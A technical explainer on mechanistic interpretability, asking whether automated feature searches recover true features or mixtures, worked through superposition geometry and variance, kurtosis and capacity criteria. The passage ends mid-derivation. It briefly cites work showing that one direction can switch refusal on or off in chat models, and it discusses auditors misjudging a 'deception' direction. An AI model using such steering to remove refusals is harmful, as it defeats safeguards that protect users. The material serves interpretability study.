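# Whether automated feature search finds true features or mixtures of several features

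## What features are and what a search for them does

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. If a layer produces n numbers, they give each input a position in an n-dimensional activation space. In modern language models, n is in the thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, try to work out which properties of the input these positions record. An automated feature search does part of this work by scoring directions in activation space according to some rule and keeping the best ones. A high-scoring direction may represent one property or a mixture of several, and the score alone may not show which.

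### Features as directions

A direction in activation space is an arrow of length one, written w. The dot product w·h measures how far an activation h extends along w. To calculate it, we multiply each coordinate of w by the matching coordinate of h and add up the products. The dot product of two directions is called their overlap. It equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles, and −1 for opposite directions.

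A feature is a property that the network represents. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, ask for two things before a structure in activation space counts as the feature for some concept. Its activity must predict the concept, and it must be causally relevant to what the model does with the concept. Most searches add a further assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, on which each feature has one fixed direction and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength:

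h ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of feature 1 and x₁ is its strength on the current input. Lionel Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the idea with the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table". If a network represents grammatical number linearly, the last word's activation along some direction predicts that the subject is plural, and adding a suitable vector to the activation makes "are" more likely relative to "is". A vector that changes behaviour in this way is called a steering vector. Levine also cites Arditi and colleagues, who found that in each of several publicly released chat models, a single direction both predicts whether the model will refuse a request and can be used to turn refusal on or off.

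Barez and colleagues list exceptions to the hypothesis, in which representations lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings. They add that a direction that steers refusal may be only one of the ways a model represents refusal, or only part of the representation.

### Superposition, with three features in a plane

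A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. A network that stores more than n features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. The researchers generated inputs as lists of artificial features, each of them zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network was trained to compress each list into fewer numbers with a matrix W and then rebuild it with the same matrix transposed, a constant offset, and a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the researchers had defined the features themselves, they could read the true feature directions from the columns of W. These known directions provide a ground truth for checking the results of a feature search.

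When most features were active on every input, the network stored only the most important ones, as many as it had dimensions. As features became rarer, it began to store extra ones on overlapping directions, arranged in opposed pairs, triangles and pentagons. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

The triangle consists of three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −1/2.

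| Features active, at strength 1 | Activation h | Readings along d₁, d₂, d₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the readings along the other two directions should be zero but are −1/2, an error called interference. The ReLU sets these negative readings to zero, so the plane can hold three features without error if only one is active at a time. When two features are active, interference reduces each of their readings from 1 to 1/2. When all three are active at equal strength, the activation is the same as for an input with no active features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder can then tell the two inputs apart. The arrangement therefore works well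 only when features rarely occur together.

Interference can also be positive. Levine places five features at the corners of a regular pentagon and switches on two neighbours, so the reading for each is 1.31 instead of 1. A ReLU does not remove this excess. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues learned a negative offset that reduced small positive interference, but it also shrank the real signals.

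The Welch bound, a classical inequality that Shi and colleagues cite, implies that among any three directions in a plane, some pair must overlap by at least 1/2 in absolute value. For a million directions in 4,000 dimensions, the bound is only about 0.016. This makes superposition plausible in language models, where a great many features could share a layer while each interferes only slightly with the others.

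### Mixtures are a different thing

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer, and therefore a direction. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons because there are fewer neurons than features, but it is not the only cause. Shi and colleagues take two features that sit on separate neurons and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, although the two directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Both surveys also cite Lecomte and colleagues, who found polysemantic neurons in networks with enough room to give every feature its own dimension. The random starting weights had put several features on one neuron, and training had left them there. For such reasons, Barez and colleagues still call superposition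 in large language models a hypothesis.

A mixture is a direction that combines several features. If two features are at right angles, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), they are not in superposition, but the direction w = (0.71, 0.71) is still a mixture because it overlaps each of them by 0.71. Superposition describes how a network stores its features, whereas a mixture is a direction that a person or program has picked out. The literature often conflates the two, and some authors add to the confusion by calling a mixture a "polysemantic superposition".

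Superposition makes mixtures harder to recognise. In the triangle, even the correct direction d₁ gives a non-zero reading when feature 2 or feature 3 is active, so a response to several features does not prove that a direction is a mixture. The sum d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃, so a search that ignores sign and returns this direction has found feature 3, although a detector that counts only positive readings along it fires for features 1 and 2.

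Sometimes the network itself stores a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on pairs of features, a and b, that always switched on and off together. Where the network had room for only one feature from a pair, it stored the combination (a + b)/√2 and dropped the difference. A search that returns this combination correctly finds what the network stores, but not the two separate features in the data.

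### What a search consists of

People first looked for features inside networks by hand. Barez and colleagues describe studies from around 2015 in which researchers inspected single neurons and found some that tracked quotation marks, line lengths or brackets. This was slow even for neurons, and there are far more directions than neurons. Levine explains that the number of directions that fit in a space with every pair nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. Lists of candidate features for large models now contain millions of entries, too many for any team to check one at a time.

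A trained network comes with no list of its feature directions. If the directions were known, it would be easier to work out which features are active and how strongly. Compressed sensing gives conditions under which this can be done exactly, even when features far outnumber dimensions. Older research on disentanglement, which tries to separate the underlying factors in data, generally assumed that there were no more features than dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) contrasts this with dictionary learning, the family of methods that looks for an overcomplete set of features, meaning more features than dimensions.

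A feature search has two parts. The criterion, J(w), gives every direction w a number. The optimiser looks for the direction of length one at which that number is largest, or smallest if J measures an error. Either part can fail: an optimiser that improves w by small steps may stop at a local peak even where the criterion is sound. Some criteria score a whole set of directions together. Searches in current use fall into four kinds:

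- A search on activation statistics computes J from the spread of the readings w·h over many inputs.
- A search on the model's response computes J from how much the later layers or the output change when the activation moves along w.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active units, called latents, out of a large set, each latent having its own direction.
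- A search for a named concept starts from examples that a person has labelled and looks for the direction that goes with the label.

### Two senses of "true feature"

Whether a search has succeeded depends on what its result should match, and the word "feature" has more than one meaning. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that writers use it both for a component inside the model and for the property of the input that the component stands for. A more important ambiguity for a search is that a true feature may be either a factor that generated the data or a variable that the model computes with and later layers use. Researchers in causal representation learning use the first sense, and their central question, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), is whether observations suffice to identify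 such factors.

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes "features of the activations" from "features of the model" and collects cases where the two differ. In the simplest case, a network receives two numbers that happen to lie on a complicated curve in all the available data. The network treats the two numbers as unrelated, but anyone who studies the activations will find the curve and may take it for something the network has learned.

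Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four latents will tend to learn one latent for each kind of object, because it then needs only one active latent per input instead of two. "Blue square" is a valid category of the data, but it is a mixture of blue and square, which the model uses as separate variables.

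There is evidence that real searches have the same weakness as the ones in these thought experiments. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the latents rebuilt the activations about as faithfully as latents from trained models did, and automatic explanations fitted them about as well. A network with random weights has learned no features, so the structure behind those scores must come from the text and the architecture.

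Intervening on activations can partly address this problem. If moving an activation along some direction changes nothing downstream, the model is not using that direction on those inputs. Shi and colleagues therefore require separate evidence that a search has recovered a direction and that the network relies on it. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition at all. A larger sparse autoencoder often divides a feature into several finer ones, and they see no reason why one level of detail should be the real one, just as biology does not have to choose between cells and organs. This objection is strong for language models but much weaker for a toy network whose builder chose the features and trained the network to report each of them, which is why so much of the firm evidence about feature searches comes from toy networks.

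### The question, and what a wrong answer costs

Let w* be the direction with the best score. Its overlap with each feature direction shows whether the search has found a single feature. This is a better test than asking whether w* is a weighted sum of several feature directions, because in an overcomplete set the direction of a single feature can also be a weighted sum of others, as d₃ is of d₁ and d₂ in the triangle. If w* overlaps some feature direction by 1 or −1, the search has recovered that feature; order, sign and scale do not matter. An equal blend of two features at right angles overlaps each by only 0.71, and an equal blend of four by 0.5. Participants in a 2022 online exchange raised the possibility that a criterion can give such a blend a higher score than any of the features in it.

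Suppose an auditor runs a search, looks at the inputs on which w* reads highest, and labels it "deception", but w* is in fact an equal blend of deception and fiction, two features at right angles. A story with no deceit and a factual report with deceit then both give a reading of 0.71, so no alarm threshold can separate them. Adding w* to the activations to test the model's reaction strengthens both features at once, so any change in behaviour may be due to either. Deleting w* from the activations removes only half of the deception signal and gives an input that contains deception alone a reading of −1/2 for fiction. If the model then behaves well, the auditor may conclude too soon that the danger is gone.

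A direction with a bad label may still be a single feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from a feature whose name fits only some of the inputs that activate it. Such a direction might blend two meanings, or it might be a single feature for a run of letters that the two words share. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network uses consistently but people have no word for, and a direction for one of these would look like a jumble to anyone trying to name it. An auditor can fix a misnamed feature by writing a better description, but has to replace a mixture with a different direction.

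## How the shape of the criterion favours one feature or a mixture

### The capacity proposal and the objection to it

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget that training divides among features. They call a feature's share of the budget its capacity. If W_i is the vector by which the network represents feature i at strength 1, the capacity of feature i is

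C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

The sum in the denominator runs over all the features, including i, so any overlap with another feature lowers the capacity. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature the network does not represent has a capacity of 0. In the triangle of three features at 120 degrees, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, the dimension of the plane, and no arrangement of features in the plane can exceed that total.

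The marginal return on a feature's capacity, −dL/dC_i, is how much the network's loss, L, would fall if the feature had slightly more capacity. The best allocation equalises the marginal returns of all features that receive a partial share, because if one had a higher return, the network could lower its loss by moving capacity to it. Kshitij Sachan, one of the paper's authors, wrote in a forum discussion of the work in October 2022 that a network gives features whole dimensions of their own when returns are increasing and makes them share dimensions when returns are decreasing.

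Alex Flint, a participant in that discussion, wondered whether further training could alter the returns so that features stopped sharing. This would require knowing the features, which Flint suggested finding by optimisation, without a list in advance. A program would search over linear combinations of the inputs, such as the pixels of an image, for the one with the most negative dL/dC, adjust the network to deal with it, and repeat. In a second version, the program would look for the combination with the smallest absolute dL/dC, treat it as the least important feature, and mask it out of the inputs, repeating until the remaining features fitted into the network without sharing.

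Adam Jermyn, another co-author of the paper, thought the idea worth trying but expected a problem. On a model whose features were already known, the search might return a mixture that used capacity better than any of the real features. Jermyn's reason was that dL/dC is not linear in the feature's vector, so a combination of features can have a more extreme value than any of its parts.

### The marginal return is a sum of squares

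The toy network in the paper is simple enough to check this. It receives independent inputs x_i, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and has to output the weighted sum y = Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. It has fewer neurons than inputs, and each neuron squares what it receives. Scherlis and colleagues show that the average loss is

L = (K − 1) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

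Here n_i is the squared length of W_i, and K is the average of x_i⁴, or kurtosis, which is high for inputs that are usually zero and occasionally large. The first term penalises the network for giving features the wrong weight, and the second penalises interference. When K is large, interference matters relatively little, and sharing pays. After rewriting the loss in terms of capacities, the paper arrives at a short formula for the derivative:

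dL/dC_i = −2 n_i² / C_i²

The definition of capacity simplifies this further. If w is W_i scaled to length one, then n_i/C_i equals S(w) = Σ_j (w·W_j)², the sum of the squared dot products of w with all the feature vectors. The derivative is −2S(w)², and the same expression gives a score for any direction w, whether or not it belongs to a feature. Squaring and doubling positive numbers preserves their order, so Flint's first search amounts to maximising S and the second to minimising it.

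Suppose two features have vectors of length one that overlap by 1/2. The scores are as follows.

| Direction w | Overlap with each feature | S(w) | dL/dC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature | 1 and 1/2 | 1.25 | −3.125 |
| Their sum, scaled to length one | 0.87 and 0.87 | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| Their difference | 1/2 and −1/2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The sum of the two features has a more negative derivative than either feature, as Jermyn feared. The second version of the search also fails, because the difference between the features has the smallest value. Masking out the difference as an unimportant feature would damage both real features.

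In general, S(w) is the quadratic form wᵀMw, where M = WWᵀ. Among unit vectors, its largest and smallest values occur at eigenvectors of M, the directions that M stretches without turning. Because M is symmetric, eigenvectors with different scores are at right angles to one another, so feature vectors that overlap cannot all be eigenvectors with different scores.

A more basic difficulty is that M contains no information about which rotation of the inputs lines up with the true features. Rotating the input coordinates leaves WWᵀ, and therefore M, unchanged. This also makes Flint's search feasible, because a program can compute M from any rotated version of the true inputs, such as decorrelated and rescaled pixels, without knowing the features.

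### A rule for features at right angles

To find out which criteria avoid this, it helps to start with features that do not overlap. Let d₁, …, d_n be feature directions at right angles, and let a_i be the overlap of the candidate w with d_i. Because w has length one, the squares of the overlaps add up to 1. Consider the criterion

J(w) = |a₁|^p + |a₂|^p + … + |a_n|^p

in which p is the exponent. A single feature has one overlap of 1 and scores 1 for every p. An even mixture of k features has k overlaps of 1/√k, so its score is k × k^(−p/2), or k^(1−p/2).

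| Exponent p | Single feature | Even mixture of 2 | Even mixture of 4 | Even mixture of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

A search that maximises J therefore finds single features if p is above 2 and mixtures if p is below 2. At p = 2, every direction has the same score, by Pythagoras's theorem. Minimising J reverses these outcomes, which is why penalising the sum of absolute values (p = 1) can encourage sparse solutions.

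The same rule holds for uneven mixtures. No overlap can exceed 1 in absolute value, so for p above 2 each |a_i|^p is at most a_i², and J is at most 1. J equals 1 only when every overlap is 0, 1 or −1, which is true only of a single feature. For p below 2 the inequality is reversed, so single features have the lowest possible score. An even mixture of all n features has the highest.

For p above 2, an optimiser that climbs in small steps will not settle on a mixture either, because the only peaks of J are the features and their opposites. If a direction overlaps two features, shifting some weight from the smaller overlap to the larger, while keeping the length at one, raises J. If the two overlaps are equal, a shift either way raises it. With two features and p = 4, for instance, J equals (3 + cos 4θ)/4 at an angle θ from the first feature, so it falls from 1 at the first feature to 0.5 halfway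 to the second, then rises to 1 again at the second.

A real search cannot compute J, because the overlaps depend on feature directions that are not yet known. But many quantities it can measure behave like J with some exponent p. If features vary independently and by equal amounts, the variance of the readings along w is proportional to the sum of a_i², which gives p = 2, while the excess kurtosis of the readings gives p = 4. For a criterion based on the model's response, the exponent depends on how the later layers process the activation and has to be measured.

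### Why the constraint matters as much as the exponent

A linear criterion favours a mixture of features over any single one, although Jermyn's explanation suggests it would be safe. Let J = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the overlaps of a unit vector w with two features at right angles, and c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 3 are the features' importances. The first-order change in a model's output when an activation moves slightly along w has this form. The features score 4 and 3, but the direction with overlaps 0.8 and 0.6 scores 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, the highest score for any unit vector. With more features, the highest-scoring direction includes all of them in proportion to their importances.

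The result is different if the candidates are weighted averages of the features, with overlaps that are never negative and add up to 1. The score is then a weighted average of 4 and 3, so it cannot exceed 4, and only the first feature reaches that value. Jermyn's remark about linearity is correct for these candidates. On the sphere, linear and nonlinear criteria can both fail.

The difference comes from how the criterion changes when w moves slightly away from the first feature. On the sphere, tilting w by a small angle t reduces the first overlap from 1 to about 1 − t²/2 and raises the second from 0 to about t. The criterion loses 4 × t²/2 and gains 3t, so a tilt of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, loses 0.02 and gains 0.3. With weighted averages, moving the same amount t of weight loses 4t and gains 3t, so the criterion falls. If the criterion has an exponent p, the gain from the tilt on the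 sphere is 3t^p. For small t, this is larger than a loss proportional to t² when p is below 2 and smaller when p is above 2, which explains the threshold in the table.

The threshold depends on the constraint. If the search keeps |a₁|^q + … + |a_n|^q equal to 1, where q = 2 gives the sphere and q = 1 fixes the sum of the absolute overlaps, an even mixture of k features scores k^(1−p/q). A single feature therefore scores higher when p is greater than q. With q = 1, even a sum of squares favours single features, giving a score of 1 for a single feature and 1/4 for an even mixture of four.

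It would be convenient to search under that constraint, but a program can only impose it on coordinates it already has, and here it would need the feature directions. In Flint's setting the coordinates are pixels. If the absolute pixel weights had to add up to 1, a linear criterion would pick out a single pixel. If the coordinates are neurons, the same search returns a single neuron, whether or not it is polysemantic. The unit sphere has no special directions, so it does not bias the search towards single pixels or neurons, but then only the criterion can separate features from mixtures.

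### Features of unequal importance

Real features differ in how often they occur and how much they affect the output. If feature i has a positive importance c_i, the criterion becomes J = Σ c_i|a_i|^p, and the case p = 2 changes most. When the features are at right angles, their squared overlaps add up to 1, so J for p = 2 is a weighted average of the importances and is highest in the direction of the most important feature. A search could find that direction, then look only at directions at right angles to it to find the second most important feature, and so on. This method fails when two features are equally important, because all their mixtures score the same as they do, and when features overlap, as the capacity example showed.

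Even when the features are at right angles and all differ in importance, ranking directions by this score can place a mixture above a real feature. If two features have importances 4 and 1, their equal mixture scores 2.5, higher than the second feature's 1. A program that kept only the top few from a long list of candidates might keep several such mixtures and discard the second feature.

When the exponent is raised to 4, the even mixture still outscores the weaker feature, since the two features score 4 and 1 and the mixture scores 1.25. But the mixture is no longer near a peak. As the direction turns from the first feature to the second, the score falls from 4 to 0.8 at an angle of 63 degrees, then rises to 1. For any exponent p above 2, every feature with positive importance is a peak, because tilting away from it by a small angle t lowers the score by an amount proportional to t² and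 raises it only by an amount proportional to t^p. A search for peaks can therefore find features that a ranking by score would miss.

Less important features are harder to find. In the example, a search that climbs from a random direction between the two features reaches the less important one only if it starts within 27 degrees of it. With an importance ratio of 100 to 1, it has to start within 6 degrees. Many starting points may lead to the same few features, so agreement between repeated runs does not show that the search has found every feature.

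When p is below 2, maximising J gives a mixture whose overlaps are proportional to c_i^(1/(2−p)). For two features with importances 4 and 1, the best direction overlaps them in the ratio 4 to 1 when p = 1 and 16 to 1 when p = 1.5. As p approaches 2, the mixture gets closer to the most important feature, so a search can return nearly a single feature even when the exponent is too low to separate features in general. Minimising J with p below 2 instead makes each feature a local minimum, but any directions that the network does not use have the lowest score, which is zero.

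### Thresholds and ceilings

A network's response to a feature rarely follows a single power law over its whole range. It may be zero until the feature is strong enough, as with a ReLU and a negative offset, or it may level off once the feature is fully active. If a search pushes an activation a distance s along w, feature i receives a push of s × a_i, and the criterion adds up the separate responses. The next table compares a single feature with an even mixture of four under two response curves. The threshold curve is zero up to a push of 1 and then rises with slope 1. The ceiling curve is t⁴/(1 + t⁴) for a push of t, which is close to t⁴ when t is small and never exceeds 1.

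| Push s | Threshold: single feature | Threshold: mixture of 4 | Ceiling: single feature | Ceiling: mixture of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.99 | 3.34 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 1.00 | 3.90 |

With the threshold, a push of 2 activates a single feature but leaves all four parts of the mixture at the edge of activation. The two directions score equally at a push of 3, and the mixture scores higher beyond that because the response is nearly linear far above the threshold. With the curve that has a ceiling, the ranking reverses earlier, at a push of about 1.41. Once a single feature has almost reached its maximum, pushing it further adds little, so the search gains more by spreading the push over several features.

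The same network and formula can therefore lead to a single feature at one step size and a mixture at another. An exponent measured with small pushes is not enough to predict what a search with large pushes will find.

The reversal happens when each feature's response levels off before the criterion adds the responses up. If only the total levels off, for example because the search measures a quantity that approaches a maximum, the ranking of directions does not change, for the same reason that squaring S(w) did not change the winner in the capacity example.

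### Three features in a plane

The rule about exponents above and below 2 depends on the features being at right angles. Features in superposition are not at right angles, and the triangle shows how much this can change the result. Its features lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so a direction at angle θ overlaps them by cos θ, cos(θ − 120°) and cos(θ − 240°). The table compares feature 1, at 0 degrees, with the direction at 30 degrees, which is a mixture of feature 1 and the reverse of feature 3. The mixture overlaps the three features by 0.87, 0 and −0.87.

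| Criterion | Score at feature 1 | Score at the 30-degree mixture | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute overlaps | 2 | 1.73 | Features |
| Sum of squares | 1.5 | 1.5 | All directions tie |
| Sum of absolute cubes | 1.25 | 1.30 | Mixtures |
| Sum of signed cubes | 0.75 | 0 | Features |
| Sum of fourth powers | 1.125 | 1.125 | All directions tie |
| Sum of sixth powers | 1.03 | 0.84 | Features |

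Squares give 3/2 in every direction and fourth powers give 9/8, so neither distinguishes a feature from a mixture. This is surprising for fourth powers, because they clearly separated features from mixtures when the features were at right angles.

The explanation lies in how powers of a cosine break up into waves. The square of cos θ is a constant plus a wave that repeats twice per turn. The fourth power contains a constant and waves that repeat two and four times. When we add three copies shifted by 120 degrees, every wave cancels unless its number of repeats is a multiple of three. Nothing but the constant survives from squares or fourth powers. The cube contains waves with one and three repeats, and the second of these survives:

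cos³ θ + cos³(θ − 120°) + cos³(θ − 240°) = (3/4) cos 3θ

The sum of signed cubes reaches its maximum at the features, which lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The sum of sixth powers is 15/16 + (3/32) cos 6θ, which has six peaks, at the features and their opposites, but varies by only 10 per cent above and below its average. Noise in the measurements could therefore hide the peaks more easily in a search on sixth powers than in one on signed cubes.

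For sums of absolute overlaps raised to a power, the triangle reverses the earlier rule for some exponents. Maximising the sum gives features for exponents below 2, mixtures between 2 and 4, and features again above 4. At a feature, the other two absolute overlaps are 1/2 instead of zero, which adds enough to the sum to change whether features or mixtures score higher. The signed cube avoids this reversal because negative overlaps lower a direction's score instead of raising it. This helps only if the features have a consistent sign, as they do when each is either absent or present with positive strength.

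### Criteria that give every direction the same score

The triangle's ties are examples of a general pattern. A set of points on a sphere is a spherical t-design if averaging any polynomial of degree t or less over the points gives its average over the whole sphere. For a fixed w and a whole number p, (w·d)^p is a polynomial of degree p in the coordinates of d. Its average over the sphere doesn't depend on the direction of w, since the sphere looks the same from every direction. So if the feature directions d form a t-design, the sum of (w·d)^p over them is the same for every direction of w, for each whole number p up to t.

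The three directions of the triangle form a 2-design. Even powers ignore signs, so for them we can add the three opposite directions. The resulting hexagon is a 5-design, which explains the tie at the fourth power. Features are even harder to pick out in the pentagons that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks. A pentagon and its opposites form a regular decagon, which is a 9-design, so even powers up to the eighth are the same in every direction. The tenth power peaks at the features, but the peaks are less than 1 per cent above the average. Signed cubes give zero in every direction, and the fifth power is the first signed power that separates the five features.

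Such arrangements exist in higher dimensions too. Any two of the six axes through opposite corners of an icosahedron overlap by only 0.45, yet the fourth powers of the axes' overlaps with any direction in three-dimensional space sum to 1.2. In 24 dimensions, the shortest vectors of the Leech lattice give 98,280 directions for which the corresponding sum is constant for every even power up to the tenth.

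Ties at the second power don't require such special geometry, and training alone can produce them. In the quadratic toy network of Scherlis and colleagues, the best allocation of capacity gives all the partly represented features the same value of n_i/C_i, and their vectors form a single block in which the matrix WWᵀ stretches every direction equally. For example, six equally important features might share three dimensions, with v_i = 1 and each input equal to 3 or −3 one time in nine and zero otherwise, which gives a kurtosis of 9. At the optimum, each feature has a capacity of 1/2 and a squared length of 0.8. The derivative dL/dC is then −2 × (0.8/0.5)², or −5.12, for all six features and for every other direction in the space.

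Jermyn's worry therefore takes a different form in a perfectly trained version of this network. Features that share dimensions tie with their mixtures, so Flint's search would return whichever direction it started from. The first version of the search does work for any feature important enough to have its own dimension, because that feature's derivative is more negative than those of the shared features. The search thus finds the easiest features but doesn't help with superposition. If training stops short of the optimum, the shared features no longer tie exactly, and a mixture may score highest, as in the example of two overlapping vectors.

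A quadratic criterion cannot be repaired for large models, because a quadratic form contains too few numbers to determine the features. In n dimensions, a quadratic form is fixed by n(n + 1)/2 numbers, which is about 8 million for n = 4,000. Describing a million feature directions takes 3,999 numbers each, or about 4 billion in total. Many different sets of features therefore give the same quadratic form, and no analysis of it can recover the right set without further information. A form built from fourth powers has about 10 trillion numbers at this size, so this objection does not apply to it.

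The fourth-power form for the triangle was constant even though such a form in the plane has five coefficients, more than the three angles that describe the features. Having enough coefficients therefore does not guarantee that the criterion will favour features over mixtures. However, an exact tie at the fourth power requires at least n(n + 1)/2 features in n dimensions. The triangle and the icosahedron have exactly this minimum in two and three dimensions. In 4,000 dimensions the minimum is about 8 million, so a million features could not produce an exact tie.

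A rough calculation compares a sum of squares with a sum of fourth powers for a million equally important features with random directions in those 4,000 dimensions. Under a sum of squares, an average direction scores 250, because the tiny overlaps with a million features add up, and a true feature scores about 251. The highest-scoring direction, at about 283, is a mixture of a vast number of features, each overlapping it only slightly. Under a sum of fourth powers, the tiny overlaps add very little, so an average direction scores 0.19, an even mixture of four features about 0.44, and a true feature about 1.19. True features therefore score well above ordinary directions and simple mixtures, but the calculation does not rule out some unusual direction with a higher score, and the features of a trained network are unlikely to have random directions.

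## Searches that use the statistics of activations

Searches that use activation statistics are the simplest kind, because they need no labels and no access to later layers. Two common criteria are variance, which is based on the squared deviation from the mean, and excess kurtosis, which is based on the fourth power of that deviation.

### Variance and principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) presents PCA as the solution to a fitting problem. After subtracting the average activation from each activation, we look for k directions whose weighted sums best approximate the results. The top k principal components give the best fit, but any other k directions that span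 the same subspace fit equally well, so a good fit doesn't show which directions within the subspace are features.

PCA's components are always at right angles, so they cannot match features that overlap. PCA can also fail when the features are at right angles. Suppose two such features each have a variance of 1 and their strengths have a correlation of only 0.01. The variance along a unit vector w in their plane is then 1 + 0.02a₁a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the overlaps of w with the features. This is largest when the overlaps are equal, so PCA returns the sum and the difference of the two features, which are equal mixtures of both.

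One way to choose among the equally good fits is to restrict the signs, as in non-negative matrix factorisation, which Hänni and colleagues describe. It allows only non-negative strengths and coordinates. McGrath and colleagues applied it to 640,000 activations from the chess program AlphaZero, each made up of 256 numbers. They summarised these activations with 36 directions, some of which matched recognisable chess concepts. They chose 36 after trying other numbers. A factorisation with 37 directions may share none with the one that has 36, whereas adding a 37th principal component leaves the first 36 unchanged.

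### Independent components and kurtosis

*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces its method, ICA, with the example of two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices. ICA can recover both voices from the recordings alone if the voices are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other. In a neural network, the features correspond to the voices, and the coordinates of the activation correspond to the microphones.

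Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on the central limit theorem. A sum of independent quantities usually has a distribution closer to a Gaussian, or bell curve, than the quantities themselves do. Readings along a mixture of features therefore tend to look more Gaussian than readings along a single feature, so ICA searches for the directions whose readings look least Gaussian.

ICA first whitens the activations, transforming them so that every direction has a variance of 1. If the features are independent and no more numerous than the dimensions, whitening also puts their directions at right angles. Hyvärinen and Oja describe this as half the solution, because only a rotation remains. PCA cannot find that rotation, since all directions now have the same variance.

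Excess kurtosis is a common measure of departure from a Gaussian. For a reading y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3, which makes it zero for a Gaussian. The excess kurtosis of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their individual values, provided that we do not rescale each to variance 1, and multiplying a quantity by a multiplies its value by a⁴. For independent features of unit variance at right angles, the excess kurtosis along w is therefore

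κ(w) = a₁⁴κ₁ + a₂⁴κ₂ + …

where κ₁ is the excess kurtosis of feature 1. This is the criterion with exponent 4, in which each feature's own excess kurtosis takes the place of its importance.

If a feature is either on or off and fires on a fraction r of inputs, its excess kurtosis is 1/(r(1 − r)) − 6.

| Firing rate | Single feature | Even mixture of 2 | Even mixture of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 995 | 497.5 | 99.5 |
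| 1% | 95 | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 21.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −2 | −1 | −0.2 |

A feature that fires 1 per cent of the time has an excess kurtosis of about 95, twice that of an even mixture of two such features. When features fire about 21 per cent of the time, they and their mixtures all have an excess kurtosis of zero, so this measure cannot separate them. Between 21 and 79 per cent, the values are negative. ICA usually maximises the absolute value, because a search for the largest positive value would rank a feature that is on half the time as the worst possible direction.

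Rare features rank highest. An even mixture of ten features that each fire on one input in a thousand scores 99.5, slightly more than a single feature that fires on one in a hundred. Ranking by score could keep the mixture and discard the more common single feature, even though only single features are peaks of the score.

Kurtosis is also sensitive to outliers. In a million readings that otherwise follow a Gaussian, one reading 100 standard deviations from the mean raises the excess kurtosis from 0 to about 98. So one faulty or unusual activation can give a direction that represents no feature a higher score than a true feature that fires 1 per cent of the time.

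### Other nonlinearities, and why Gaussian features are inseparable

A search can average a function G of the reading other than its fourth power. Hyvärinen showed in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* that almost any error function can be the basis for a criterion. Hyvärinen and Oja compare the average of G with its average for a Gaussian, and state that practically any non-quadratic G works. They recommend functions such as log cosh, which grow more slowly than the fourth power and so give outliers less influence.

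To see what "practically any" leaves out, start at a feature with strength s and tilt w by a small angle t towards another independent feature. The average of G falls by approximately

(t²/2) × E[s g(s) − g′(s)]

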